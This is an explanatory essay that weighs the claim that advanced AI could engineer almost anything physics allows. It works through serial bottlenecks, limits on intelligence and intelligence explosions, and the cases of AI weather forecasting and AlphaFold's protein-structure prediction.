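# Could advanced AI let humanity engineer almost anything? The case from drug design to terraforming

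## The claim, its premises and where it came from

Some technologists and philosophers hold that artificial intelligence (AI) far beyond human ability would understand nature well enough to design almost anything the laws of physics allow. Their examples include cures for cancer, materials made to order, factories that build more factories, and a Mars where people could live in the open. Most also say these things would make humanity healthy and rich. The AI they have in mind, called advanced AI here, exceeds the best human experts in nearly every scientific and engineering field and can run as millions of fast copies. Several call it superintelligence.

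### What its proponents promise

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gave one of the most compact versions of the claim in *Superintelligence*, a short text for the website Edge. He wrote that human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. An intellect far better than the best human brains at every important kind of thinking would, he argued, remove that limit and could quickly develop "all sorts of theoretically possible technologies". His examples include medical nanotechnology, weapons of all kinds and self-replicating probes that settle space.

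Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, has put dates on what AI could make possible, but they vary between interviews. He told WIRED in 2025 that AI with the full range of human abilities could solve "root-node problems", whose solutions open whole new branches of research, and so bring cures, longer lives and new sources of energy. NDTV quoted him as saying that, if everything went well, people would "travel to the stars and colonise the galaxy", beginning in 2030. In TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, also from 2025, he put travel among the stars ten or more years away. In a conversation at Stanford in June 2026, which McDowell (2026) published, he gave "the next 10, 20, 30 years" for both star travel and the use of resources from across the solar system. Wilkins (2025), in *Google DeepMind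 CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, had already complained that AI executives' predictions tend to come with "an arbitrary timetable", and the differences between Hassabis's dates support that complaint.

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history and future of technology in his newsletter Roots of Progress, describes a similar future in which humanity has mastered biology, information, space, energy and matter. He imagines an end to ageing, and ordinary people with the strength, memory and mood of today's luckiest one per cent. Fresh water would come from the sea, metals from common clay, and some machine parts would be single molecules. AI is the focus of only one of his five areas, and much of what he imagines in the others depends on cheap energy. He calls all this speculative, and he is much less optimistic than Hassabis about space, seeing no economic use for asteroid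 mining in the foreseeable future.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that one invention could lead to all the others is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Quotations often omit the rest of the sentence, which adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge included this condition when he quoted Good.

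Good described a process of invention without saying where it would end. Bostrom later called the end point technological maturity, a state in which a civilisation has nearly every capability that physics allows. He argued in *The Future of Humanity* that people need realistic pictures of the distant future as well as the near one, because some human activities now affect the whole planet. His definition of technological maturity sets no date, and would apply whether a civilisation took fifty years to reach it or fifty thousand.

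The best-known argument that anything physics allows is achievable comes from the physicist David Deutsch, in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch holds that for any physical transformation, either the laws of nature forbid it or it is "achievable, given the right knowledge". He rules out a third possibility. If a transformation broke no law and yet could not be achieved whatever anyone learned, that would be a regular, testable fact about nature. Such facts have explanations, and the explanation would itself be a law or follow from one, so a law would forbid the transformation after all.

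The claim can sound empty, as if it meant only that people can solve a problem if they know how to solve it. Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* responds that the claim has content because Deutsch denies that there is any barrier to knowledge besides the laws of physics. It adds his caveat that solutions are possible but never guaranteed. The passage Eliason quotes in *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch* is about transformations performed "in a given time with given resources". Curing a disease within ten years is therefore a different transformation from curing it within a hundred, and physics might permit only the slower one. This matters for AI because someone can accept everything Deutsch says and still expect progress to be slow.

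### Five premises and three claims

The whole argument needs five premises:

1. Physics allows far more than anyone has built.
2. What is missing is mostly knowledge and design.
3. Advanced AI would supply these, largely by modelling nature.
4. People and machines could test, build and spread the designs in useful time.
5. The results would serve people broadly.

Its supporters often treat three claims as one. The possibility claim is that the laws of physics allow a technology and that someone with enough knowledge could build it. This depends only on the premises about physics and missing knowledge. The pace claim is that advanced AI would deliver the technology within years or decades, not centuries, which also depends on the premises about modelling and building. The benefit claim is that the technology would make people in general better off, which depends on the last premise. Deutsch's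 thesis, if correct, strongly supports the possibility claim but doesn't support the other two.

The best evidence that physics allows much more than people have engineered comes from things that already exist. *Engineering Utopia*, a chapter of an online book about superintelligence, observes that no law of physics requires pain or ageing, and cites a jellyfish, *Turritopsis nutricula*, that escapes death from old age. Crawford similarly argues that almost none of the improvements he describes in humans would go beyond what some person has already shown. These are good arguments, but they only cover what evolution has already produced somewhere. No one has deliberately warmed a planet, so the claim that such larger projects are possible relies on calculation.

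The premise that knowledge is the main shortage is weaker than it looks. *Engineering Utopia* itself blames two shortages, human intelligence and the resources people can use at their present level of intelligence. Crawford's example of supersonic travel also counts against the premise. Concorde showed that it was possible more than fifty years ago, but Crawford says it has languished since then for lack of updated technology and a way to make money. These obstacles are only partly a matter of design.

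Some existing knowledge is also in a form that nobody could write into a design. Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, gives the example of Zeiss, the German firm that makes mirrors for the most advanced chipmaking machines. If one of these mirrors were enlarged to the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Nobody at Zeiss can fully explain how the firm does it, because the skill consists of many small tricks known by different employees, some of whom don't realise they know them. Smith thinks AI could learn such tricks by watching workers through cameras and sensors and then suggesting small experiments. That would be a real gain, but it would come from time on the factory floor rather than better reasoning at a distance.

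The fullest defence of the premise about modelling nature is a conjecture by Hassabis in the interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). He reasons that most things in nature, from cells to mountains to planetary orbits, have a stable structure that evolved and lasted, so there should be a pattern in them that a neural network (a program that learns from examples) may be able to learn. In the limit, perhaps an ordinary computer could simulate or learn most natural systems. Before trying today's methods on a problem, he looks for three features: a huge space of possible answers, enough data or a good simulator to learn the shape of that space, and a clear measure of success to guide the search.

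Hassabis also concedes some limits. He suspects that no ordinary computer could solve certain problems in a practical amount of time, and he said in the same interview that AI still could not pose a really new and fruitful question. The conjecture is also based on things that have survived, but engineers want to make things that have never existed, such as a new molecule or a Martian atmosphere thick enough to hold warmth. The same patterns may apply to these things, but this needs to be tested because they have not gone through the same selection.

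Even the people making these promises do not treat broad benefit as settled. Bostrom called it an open question whether the consequences of superintelligence would be good or bad, and counted threats to humanity's existence among the possible bad ones. Hassabis said at Stanford that the gains must not go to only a few people, companies or nations, asked how anyone would ensure that, and said society needed concrete answers now. Good's condition about docility also bears on this question. The question is separate from whether the technology is possible and how soon it arrives, because a technology can arrive on schedule and still do most people no good.

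### What more intelligence can and cannot speed up

The claim depends most on the premise about testing, building and spreading designs. The most careful treatment of that premise is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who has a stake in the answer because he runs the AI company Anthropic. Amodei asks what would happen in the five to ten years after the arrival of what he calls "powerful AI". He defines this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing experiments and ordering materials. It can work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks. It has no body, though it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, separately or together, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He summarises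 this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He used the same definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay on the dangers.

Amodei rejects the idea that such a country would transform the world in seconds or days, because building hardware and performing experiments take time. He finds it just as implausible that data and social habits already hold progress back so firmly that better thinking would add very little. He can name hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would speed up progress.

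To get between the two he borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does little. Planes are then its limiting factor, the thing it is short of, so that adding more of anything else helps little. Amodei proposes treating intelligence like pilots. The marginal returns to intelligence are how much further or faster a task gets when more intelligence goes into it and everything else stays the same. They can be enormous for one task and close to nothing for another. He guesses at five factors that would become limiting once intelligence is plentiful:

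| Limiting factor | Amodei's illustration | A way round it, given time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments must wait for the result of the last | Learn from cells in a dish what used to take live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them | Help build a bigger particle accelerator |
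| Intrinsic complexity | Even a very powerful AI could forecast three bodies moving under one another's gravity only slightly further ahead than today's computers | He offers none for the general case |
| Constraints from humans | Laws, habits and governments slow things down; nuclear power and supersonic flight both worked and had less impact than they might have | Better-run clinical trials, or new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy |
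| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum of energy | None |

In a chaotic system like the three-body example, tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until the forecast is useless, and more thinking does not correct those errors.

The right-hand column gives Amodei's main reason for optimism. He expects the other factors to limit intelligence severely at first. Over the years, intelligence would increasingly get around them, though they would never disappear entirely and physical laws could not be overcome at all. He says the key question is how fast this happens and in what order. He answers it mostly for medicine, where his forecasts are bold.

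Amodei says his list is a guess, and it contains no quantities. The workarounds might also come far sooner than he allows if powerful AI helped to build much smarter AI. He does expect AI to improve itself, but he thinks the same factors would weaken the effect on the rest of science. Whether he is right depends on how much of a project is spent waiting, and on who or what can shorten the wait.

### The serial bottleneck

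A project has a serial bottleneck when some of its steps must happen one after another at a speed that thinking cannot change. For example, cells have to grow before anyone can look at them, and concrete has to set before anyone can build on it.

Let *f* be the share of a project's time that goes on waiting for the physical world. Let *r* be the factor by which someone manages to shorten that wait, and *s* the factor by which thinking speeds up. If the project used to take one unit of time, the waiting now takes *f*/*r* and the thinking takes (1 − *f*)/*s*. The old duration divided by the new one gives

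speed-up = 1 / (*f*/*r* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program runs when they can speed up only part of it.

A ten-year project with *f* = 0.6 has six years of waiting and four of thinking. Thinking ten times faster cuts the total to 6.4 years, and thinking a hundred times faster cuts it to just over six. With unlimited *s*, the thinking takes no time, but the project still takes six years, a speed-up of only 1.7 times. If the waiting also becomes five times shorter (*r* = 5), the project takes a little over fourteen months, a speed-up of 8.3 times. Shortening the wait saves nearly five years, compared with about four months for going from tenfold to a hundredfold faster thinking.

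Mathematics is at the other end of the scale, where *f* is close to zero and almost any gain in thinking turns into a gain in results. Crawford therefore expected mathematics to be "completed" early, since it needs no laboratory and a computer can check the proofs. Developments so far support this expectation. Smith reported in 2026 that an AI model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, open for 87 years, and that the best models could solve Erdős problems, the open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with almost no difficulty. Smith also remarked that daily life had hardly changed in the meantime. One would expect both the progress in mathematics and the lack of change in daily life if *f* differs so much between fields.

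The arithmetic treats waiting and thinking as separate, but good researchers plan the next experiment while the current one runs. It also covers only a single project. A million copies could pursue a million projects at once, which would produce more discoveries but wouldn't make any one of them arrive sooner. Building and distributing a product also involve waits that aren't counted in research time, so *f* is larger for a cure or a power plant than for the research behind it.

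Most important, *r* can change with the intelligence of the experimenter. A more intelligent experimenter may need three rounds of tests instead of ten, run them in parallel, or replace some with simulation. Intelligence therefore affects the result both directly, through *s*, and indirectly, through *r*. People who agree on how fast machines will think can still disagree about how fast the transformation will be, because they expect different values of *r*. Researchers dispute how much experiments would slow a very fast thinker, and the answer may differ between a chemistry laboratory and a building site.

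### Whether intelligence itself has a ceiling

All of this assumes that machines can think much better than people. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, doubts that there is so much room for improvement. His doubt follows from how he defines intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) treats it as a ratio of the new skills a system learns to theknowledge and experience it learns them from, so it measures how efficiently the system learns rather than how many skills it has.

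A ratio of that kind can have a best possible value. In posts from March 2026, which Smith quotes, Chollet objected to treating intelligence as a quantity that, like height, can increase forever. He wrote that increasing it is more like "making the ball rounder" than building a taller tower. A ball that is already nearly round can't get much rounder. He grants that smart individuals have not quite reached the optimum, and that machines will have greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he thinks people can mostly get these advantages from external tools such as computers.

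Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith also quotes, hold a similar view. They think many real-world tasks involve error that no reasoner can remove, because the events are partly random, and that people already perform close to the limit this sets. They predict that AI will not meaningfully beat trained humans at forecasting elections.

There are good replies even for someone who accepts the round-ball analogy, and the one about speed is the easiest to quantify. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superintelligence, compares transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with the fastest neurons, which fire about a hundred times a second. Even if it took a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neural spike, the machine would be about 10,000 times faster. This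 figure illustrates what hardware permits and does not forecast the speed of any actual system. Under the bottleneck formula, increasing the speedup from 100 times to 10,000 times would also make little difference to most physical projects.

Copying looks more important, because the owner of a data centre can add machine minds by adding chips, while the number of human minds depends on birth rates. Smith's most interesting reply is that an AI can hold a vast, diffuse pattern in memory whole. People working together can share what they know only through speech and writing, so a group can use a pattern only if somebody can grasp it and pass it on. Smith calls patterns that are too complicated for a person to state but regular enough to exploit "cloud laws", and offers human language as an example. Perhaps turbulence or the behaviour of plasma follows cloud laws as well, though for now that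 is a hope, and language is the one impressive precedent. If they do, Chollet is wrong to suppose that people with good tools could have got to the same place.

No one has measured how close human reasoning is to the optimum, so Chollet's view remains a conjecture. If he is right, a reasoner near the optimum cannot learn much more from the same evidence, and further progress requires new experiments. His objection leaves *s* largely unchanged, because machines could still think quickly and be copied. It matters more for *r*, because much of the hope for shortening the wait depends on machines needing fewer tests than a good scientist does. Machines that learn only slightly more efficiently than people would still need most of those tests.

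In August 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord worked out a related constraint on Good's explosion in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Economists often model self-improving AI with an equation in which capability *A* grows at a rate proportional to some power of *A*. If the power is greater than one, capability reaches infinity by a definite date. Ord (2026) points out that real self-improvement comes in rounds. An AI designs its successor, somebody trains it, and only then can the successor start work. He calls the length of a round the generation time.

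An old toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows why the length of each round of improvement matters. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if every round takes at least some minimum time, such as a week, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large the jumps are. Ord proves more generally that capability becomes infinite in finite time only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total while the gains add up without bound. He thinks a minimum time is very likely. Developing the next method of printing chips can take decades, and developing better training methods takes months. Rounds in which an AI rewrites the software around itself take seconds, but they improve too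 small a part of the system to go far alone.

Ord considers it plausible that growth would accelerate for a while, settle into a fast but steady exponential, and finally flatten. Where it would flatten is uncertain. Limits on chips, algorithms or training data could each stop growth well before intelligence reaches any limit of its own. He adds that even a perfect reasoner would need to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game against an opponent with a large enough starting advantage, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems.

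Ord notes that even if self-improvement only sped up AI research to ten times its human pace, each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress in AI. Medicine and steelmaking would not automatically keep up, because they have their own delays.

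## Predicting nature by computation: weather and proteins

To supply new designs, advanced AI would have to model natural processes well enough to predict how the designs would behave. Two old problems, forecasting the weather weeks ahead and working out a protein's shape, test that ability. Both once looked hopeless, and AI has made large gains on both. It overcame the main obstacle to predicting protein shapes, at least for a protein's usual shape. It has also made weather forecasts more accurate and reduced the computation they require, but the main obstacle to forecasting weeks ahead remains.

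### Chaos and the forecast horizon

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of what the atmosphere is doing now. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes its estimate by combining observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a recent short-range forecast, as ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains. The estimate always contains errors, and because the atmosphere is chaotic, they grow. In the simplest model they double at a steady rate:

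error(*t*) = error(0) × 2^(*t*/*T*)

Here *t* is the time since the start of the forecast and *T* is the doubling time. The forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size *E*, roughly the difference between two days picked at random from the same season. Solving for *t* gives

horizon = *T* × log₂(*E* / error(0))

Halving the starting error therefore adds one doubling time to the forecast. Measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more accurately adds only about ten doubling times, because 2^10 is 1,024. If errors double every day, that means about ten more days, and a millionfold improvement would add about twenty. These gains are small for such large improvements, but in this model anyone who could keep improving the measurements could forecast as far ahead as they liked.

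In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the real atmosphere is harder to predict than a constant *T* would imply, because errors in small swirls of air double much faster than errors in large ones. A mistake about one thunderstorm spoils the local forecast within hours, then spreads to the region and eventually to the continent. Better instruments confine the initial error to smaller scales, where it grows faster, so each improvement extends the forecast by less than the one before.

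A rough calculation shows how this produces a fixed limit. In idealised turbulence, an eddy half as wide changes in about 0.63 of the time. Suppose errors take five days to spread through weather systems 1,000 kilometres across, and 0.63 times as long at each halving of size. An error that starts at the tiniest scale then takes 5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) days, or about 13.5 days, to spread through the largest systems. Someone who knew the atmosphere perfectly down to one kilometre could extend the forecast by only about three hours by measuring anything smaller. Infinitely many of Solomonoff's doublings fit into four years by the same arithmetic. The five days is illustrative, but the sum is finite whatever the starting figure.

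The usual estimate of a two-week limit on weather forecasts is older than Lorenz's argument. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace it to a 1966 study led by Jule Charney, which found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the global atmosphere. They also note that Lorenz's 1969 model left out processes that matter for large storms, as Lorenz later acknowledged, so it is more useful for illustrating a fixed limit than for estimating its length. More recent simulations, which assume a perfect model and vary only the starting conditions, put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

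### What AI changed in forecasting

Physics-based models divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve the equations of motion for each cell. AI models learn from about forty years of past weather how the atmosphere changes over one time step, usually 6 to 24 hours. They forecast further ahead by using each prediction as the starting point for the next.

*AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나* (Lee, 2026) summarises the main results. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat ECMWF's leading physics model on more than 90 per cent of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one chip. A year later GenCast, which forecasts a range of possible outcomes, beat ECMWF's equivalent on 97.2 per cent of 1,320 measures. Google DeepMind ran both comparisons, but forecasting agencies have since adopted their own AI models. ECMWF reports improvements of up to 20 per cent, including on the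 tracks of tropical cyclones. In December 2025 the US weather agency NOAA began running a model that produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, using 0.3 per cent of the computing its physics model needs.

Researchers disagree about whether AI or physics models better forecast extreme weather. Lee reports a May 2026 study in *Science Advances* in which ECMWF's physics model consistently beat GraphCast and two Chinese models, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. A month later, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) compared the same models and found the AI forecasts more informative in most settings, even at record-breaking thresholds. The two findings may be compatible. The June comparison first statistically converts each forecast into calibrated probabilities, so a model that always predicts records too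 mildly is penalized little if it still picks out the right days. Someone using the raw forecast would still get values that are too mild. Correcting them also requires past cases, which are scarce for unprecedented events.

The success of AI weather forecasts is surprising because one earlier estimate held that learning to forecast from data would take about 10^30 years of records. That estimate assumed a forecaster who searches the past for a day almost identical to today, whereas neural networks learn a smooth rule that also covers days absent from their training data. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues think AI forecasts also work because the training data leave out the small, fast motions through which errors grow (*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, 2026).

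They tested this on a toy atmosphere, also devised by Lorenz, with 8 slow variables coupled to 256 fast ones. Some networks trained only on the slow variables at widely spaced times, while others of identical design trained on all the variables at short intervals. The networks with complete data behaved more like the toy atmosphere, including its explosive growth of tiny errors, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather showed the same pattern. Its version that moves forward 24 hours at a time has useful skill for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version that moves one hour at a time. The hourly version also takes 24 times as many steps, each of which can add errors, so this comparison alone would not be conclusive.

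Hassanzadeh and colleagues' explanation is that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of the small motions without representing the motions themselves, and so escapes their rapid error growth. One surprising piece of evidence comes from networks they trained to run backwards, which could reconstruct the weather 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. The ordinary equations cannot do this because friction and mixing, when reversed, amplify every error until the calculation fails.

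These results partly support Hassabis's conjecture that natural systems contain patterns a neural network can learn, as large-scale weather evidently does. But the networks forecast best when they leave out much of the physics, which may be part of why they do poorly on events unlike any in their training data. This weakness would matter more for planning a new climate on Mars than for everyday weather forecasts.

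### Is the limit really two weeks?

AI models have also given meteorologists a new way to test how far ahead the weather can be predicted. A computer can efficiently work out how a small change in any input to a neural network would alter the final error. Vonich and Hakim used this to search for the starting state that would have given the best forecast. They ran GraphCast, compared its forecast with the actual weather, adjusted the starting state slightly and tried again, gradually extending the period they were trying to match.

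Over 732 starting times in 2020, adjusting the starting estimate cut the average error ten days ahead by 86 per cent, and even the least successful case improved by 77 per cent. In a smaller set of 61 cases, optimised over 32 days at higher numerical precision, forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days and retained some detectable skill until day 33. The adjustments were about as large as the usual uncertainty in the starting estimate. Vonich and Hakim argue that if small-scale errors destroyed all skill after two weeks, no starting state should have produced forecasts this good. Perhaps those errors affect the large patterns only weakly.

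But Vonich and Hakim already knew how the weather had turned out, and nobody yet knows how to find such a starting state in real time. The new starting states may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast instead of describing the atmosphere better. When they fed them into Pangu-Weather, the error on day four fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast.

Vonich and Hakim's November 2026 follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, made this doubt more serious. They left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself for each forecast. Over ten days this cut the error by 76 per cent, almost as much as the 79 per cent they got from adjusting the starting state. Tuning just 1,536 numbers in a model with 36.7 million removed 71 per cent of the error on day ten. Such tuning adds no information about the atmosphere's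 starting state, so a forecast can closely track the known outcome without a better measurement of that state.

They then let Pangu-Weather act as a referee, and accepted a change to the start only if it improved both models' forecasts. GraphCast's gain from the new starts fell from 79 to 31 per cent, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14 to 21 per cent. Some of the correction therefore looks real, though the two models could share the same faults. Vonich and Hakim say the work makes them less sure of their earlier reading of the 30-day result, because they cannot tell where meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins. (Overfitting means matching the accidents of one case in a way that won't help with the next.)

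Large-scale patterns may well be predictable more than two weeks ahead, but no real-time forecast has shown this. On 4 December 2026, ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) described experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead. Forecasts at that range usually give the odds of a warmer or wetter week rather than the day it will rain. More intelligence could still extract more from existing observations, and ECMWF is testing an AI system that forecasts directly from them. Beyond that, forecasters need better measurements, and the doubling formula implies that even a large improvement in measurement would add only a few days.

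### How AlphaFold got round Levinthal's number

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. It folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Around 1960, the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that an unfolded protein can refold by itself in a test tube, so the order of the amino acids must contain enough information to fix the shape. In principle, a computer could therefore work out the shape from that order.

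In 1969, the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein chain could take a vast number of shapes. In a common version of the calculation, a chain has 100 links and each link can take three positions, which gives 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible shapes. Trying ten trillion of them per second would take about 10^27 years, yet many proteins fold in less than a second.

Levinthal concluded that a real protein cannot be searching at random. Later theorists showed that a modest energy penalty for each wrongly placed link is enough to bring the search down to a realistic time, so the enormous number of possibilities is a poor measure of how hard it is to find the right one. Similarly, rolling a hundred dice until all of them show six at once would practically never succeed, but setting aside each six as it appears and rerolling the rest takes about thirty rolls.

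Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's finished shape without retracing the folding process. It learned patterns from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 and held about 170,000 experimentally solved structures by 2020. It combines these patterns with clues from the sequences of related proteins in many species. If two links in the protein chain touch in the folded shape, a mutation in one often goes together with a compensating mutation in the other, so links that change together are probably neighbours.

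The decisive test was a 2020 competition in which teams predicted protein structures that laboratories had solved but not yet published. AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and a score of about 90 is roughly as accurate as an experimental result. By 2022 DeepMind had released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

Protein structure had all three of the features Hassabis looks for in a problem, including plenty of data, but collecting that data took thousands of scientists about fifty years. They grew crystals and measured how they scattered X-rays, and solving one structure could take months or years. AlphaFold made very good use of their work, but it couldn't have been developed without it. In a field with no such archive, somebody would have to build one before an AI could do the same.

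### Motion, rare states and the living cell

Proteins also move, and many work by switching between shapes. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind introduced in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including drug candidates. Certain proteins that tag others for destruction are open when alone and closed when attached to another molecule, but DeepMind's own paper reports that AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases. It also sometimes predicted a fixed shape for stretches of protein that have none.

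In 2024, Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues tested a harder case, proteins that can refold part of themselves into a quite different structure. They generated more than 280,000 predictions with versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3. The models captured the switch in only 35 per cent of the proteins whose structures were probably in the training data, and in one of seven proteins outside it. The researchers concluded that some of the successes came from memorising known structures rather than learning the energies that make a protein switch.

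BioEmu, a newer model that Microsoft researchers published in *Science* in 2025, generates a range of shapes for one protein and estimates how common each is. They trained it on simulations of moving proteins, half a million measurements of stability, and known structures. Its estimates of the energy difference between shapes are typically within about one kilocalorie per mole of the right value. This is impressive, but an error of that size changes the predicted ratio between two shapes about fivefold. The model could predict that a protein takes up a shape 5 per cent of the time when the true figure is 1 per cent, which matters if that shape causes a disease.

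BioEmu also treats a single protein chain in isolation. In a cell, the protein is surrounded by thousands of other kinds of molecule, and enzymes attach chemical groups to it that can change its shape and which molecules it binds to. The amount of the protein the cell makes can also vary from hour to hour. The Protein Data Bank contains little about any of this, because crystals and frozen samples mostly preserve stable shapes. Better learning methods will help, and so would many more measurements from living cells, but the cells take time to grow.

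### Processes with no shortcut

Some critics doubt that prediction by computation can keep improving, whatever the data. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software entrepreneur, argues that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict their outcome faster than by working through every step. His standard examples are rows of black and white cells in which a simple rule sets each cell's next colour from its present colour and its neighbours' colours. For some of these rules, no one knows how to find the millionth row without computing nearly everything before it. If a living cell or an ecosystem is irreducible, a perfect simulation would need as much computation as the natural process itself, and more intelligence would not reduce that amount.

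But irreducibility applies to exact details, which engineers rarely need. In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld grouped Wolfram's cells into blocks and found that the blocks often followed simpler rules, even for one rule that can carry out any computation. AI weather models succeed in much the same way, by predicting large patterns and leaving out the gusts. Nobody knows how many of the processes engineers care about have a useful coarse description, and the only way to find out is to look for one in each case.

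Another objection comes from theorems about which problems are hard for computers. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and the P versus NP question is whether a computer could also solve all of them quickly. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold in a simplified model of proteins is among the hardest problems in NP. AlphaFold does not contradict this result, because the theorem is about exact answers in the worst case and covers every possible chain. Evolution has kept chains that fold reliably, and AlphaFold only has to be nearly right about those.

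Many other hardness results rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an unproved assumption about 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. According to the hypothesis, every method must take at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* greater than zero, so each added variable multiplies the work. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis by finding a method whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. Anthropic published its own refutation, found by an internal Claude model, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

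The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained the consequences in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Results that assumed the hypothesis lose their support, though they may still be true. One such result was that no way of finding a group of *k* mutually connected points in a network is fundamentally better than trying every group of that size. The new method doesn't improve on existing ones for some other well-known problems in NP, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. P versus NP remains open.

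The refutation changes almost nothing in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method with the best bound is still an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store an input large enough to benefit. Fortnow predicted in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the leading practical method for such problems. He also wrote that people are running out of real-world tasks, apart from breaking codes, that would still require P to equal NP.

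The episode weakens arguments that advanced AI must fail because some problem is believed to be hard. An AI has now overturned one of the main such beliefs, and ordinary software was already solving many practical cases of problems that are hard in theory. Some problems still require a great deal of computation, such as calculating exactly how electrons behave in a material. Chaos is a separate difficulty. Even a proof that P equals NP that supplied a fast algorithm would not let us forecast the weather further ahead, because faster computation doesn't correct errors in the initial measurements.

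### Choosing designs that behave predictably

Optimists reasonably reply that engineers don't need to predict everything nature might do, because they can choose things that are easy to predict. Protein designers already work this way. In 2003 a team in David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington designed Top7, a protein with a fold nobody had seen in nature. Its real structure matched the design to within about the width of an atom. The team only had to find one chain that folded as they wanted, without knowing how every possible chain would fold.

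Engineers can also correct errors as they appear. In the doubling formula, an uncorrected error grows by a factor of about 10^30 over a hundred doubling times. If a controller measures and corrects the system ten times per doubling time, the error never exceeds the measurement error by more than about 7 per cent. Feedback makes long-range prediction unnecessary, provided that engineers can detect the error in time, know which way to push and can push hard enough.

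Aircraft and computer chips meet these conditions. The X-29, an experimental American aircraft from the 1980s, was so unstable that no pilot could have flown it unaided, but its computers adjusted the controls up to 40 times a second, without needing to predict each eddy around the wings. In a chip, every logic gate pushes a slightly wrong voltage back towards the value for 0 or 1, so small disturbances disappear instead of building up over billions of steps. Chaos can also help a controller, because a small push at the right moment has large effects. In the early 1980s, NASA's flight planners used the chaotic pull of the Earth, Moon and Sun to send an old spacecraft to a comet with very little fuel.

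The reply is weaker for living bodies, which engineers did not design and cannot simplify, though it works in some cases. Automated insulin pumps keep blood sugar within safe limits because a sensor can read it every few minutes and insulin reliably lowers it. But the pump has to dose cautiously, because insulin can't be removed once delivered. A treatment meant to slow ageing would be far harder to control in this way, because its harms might take decades to appear and might by then be irreversible.

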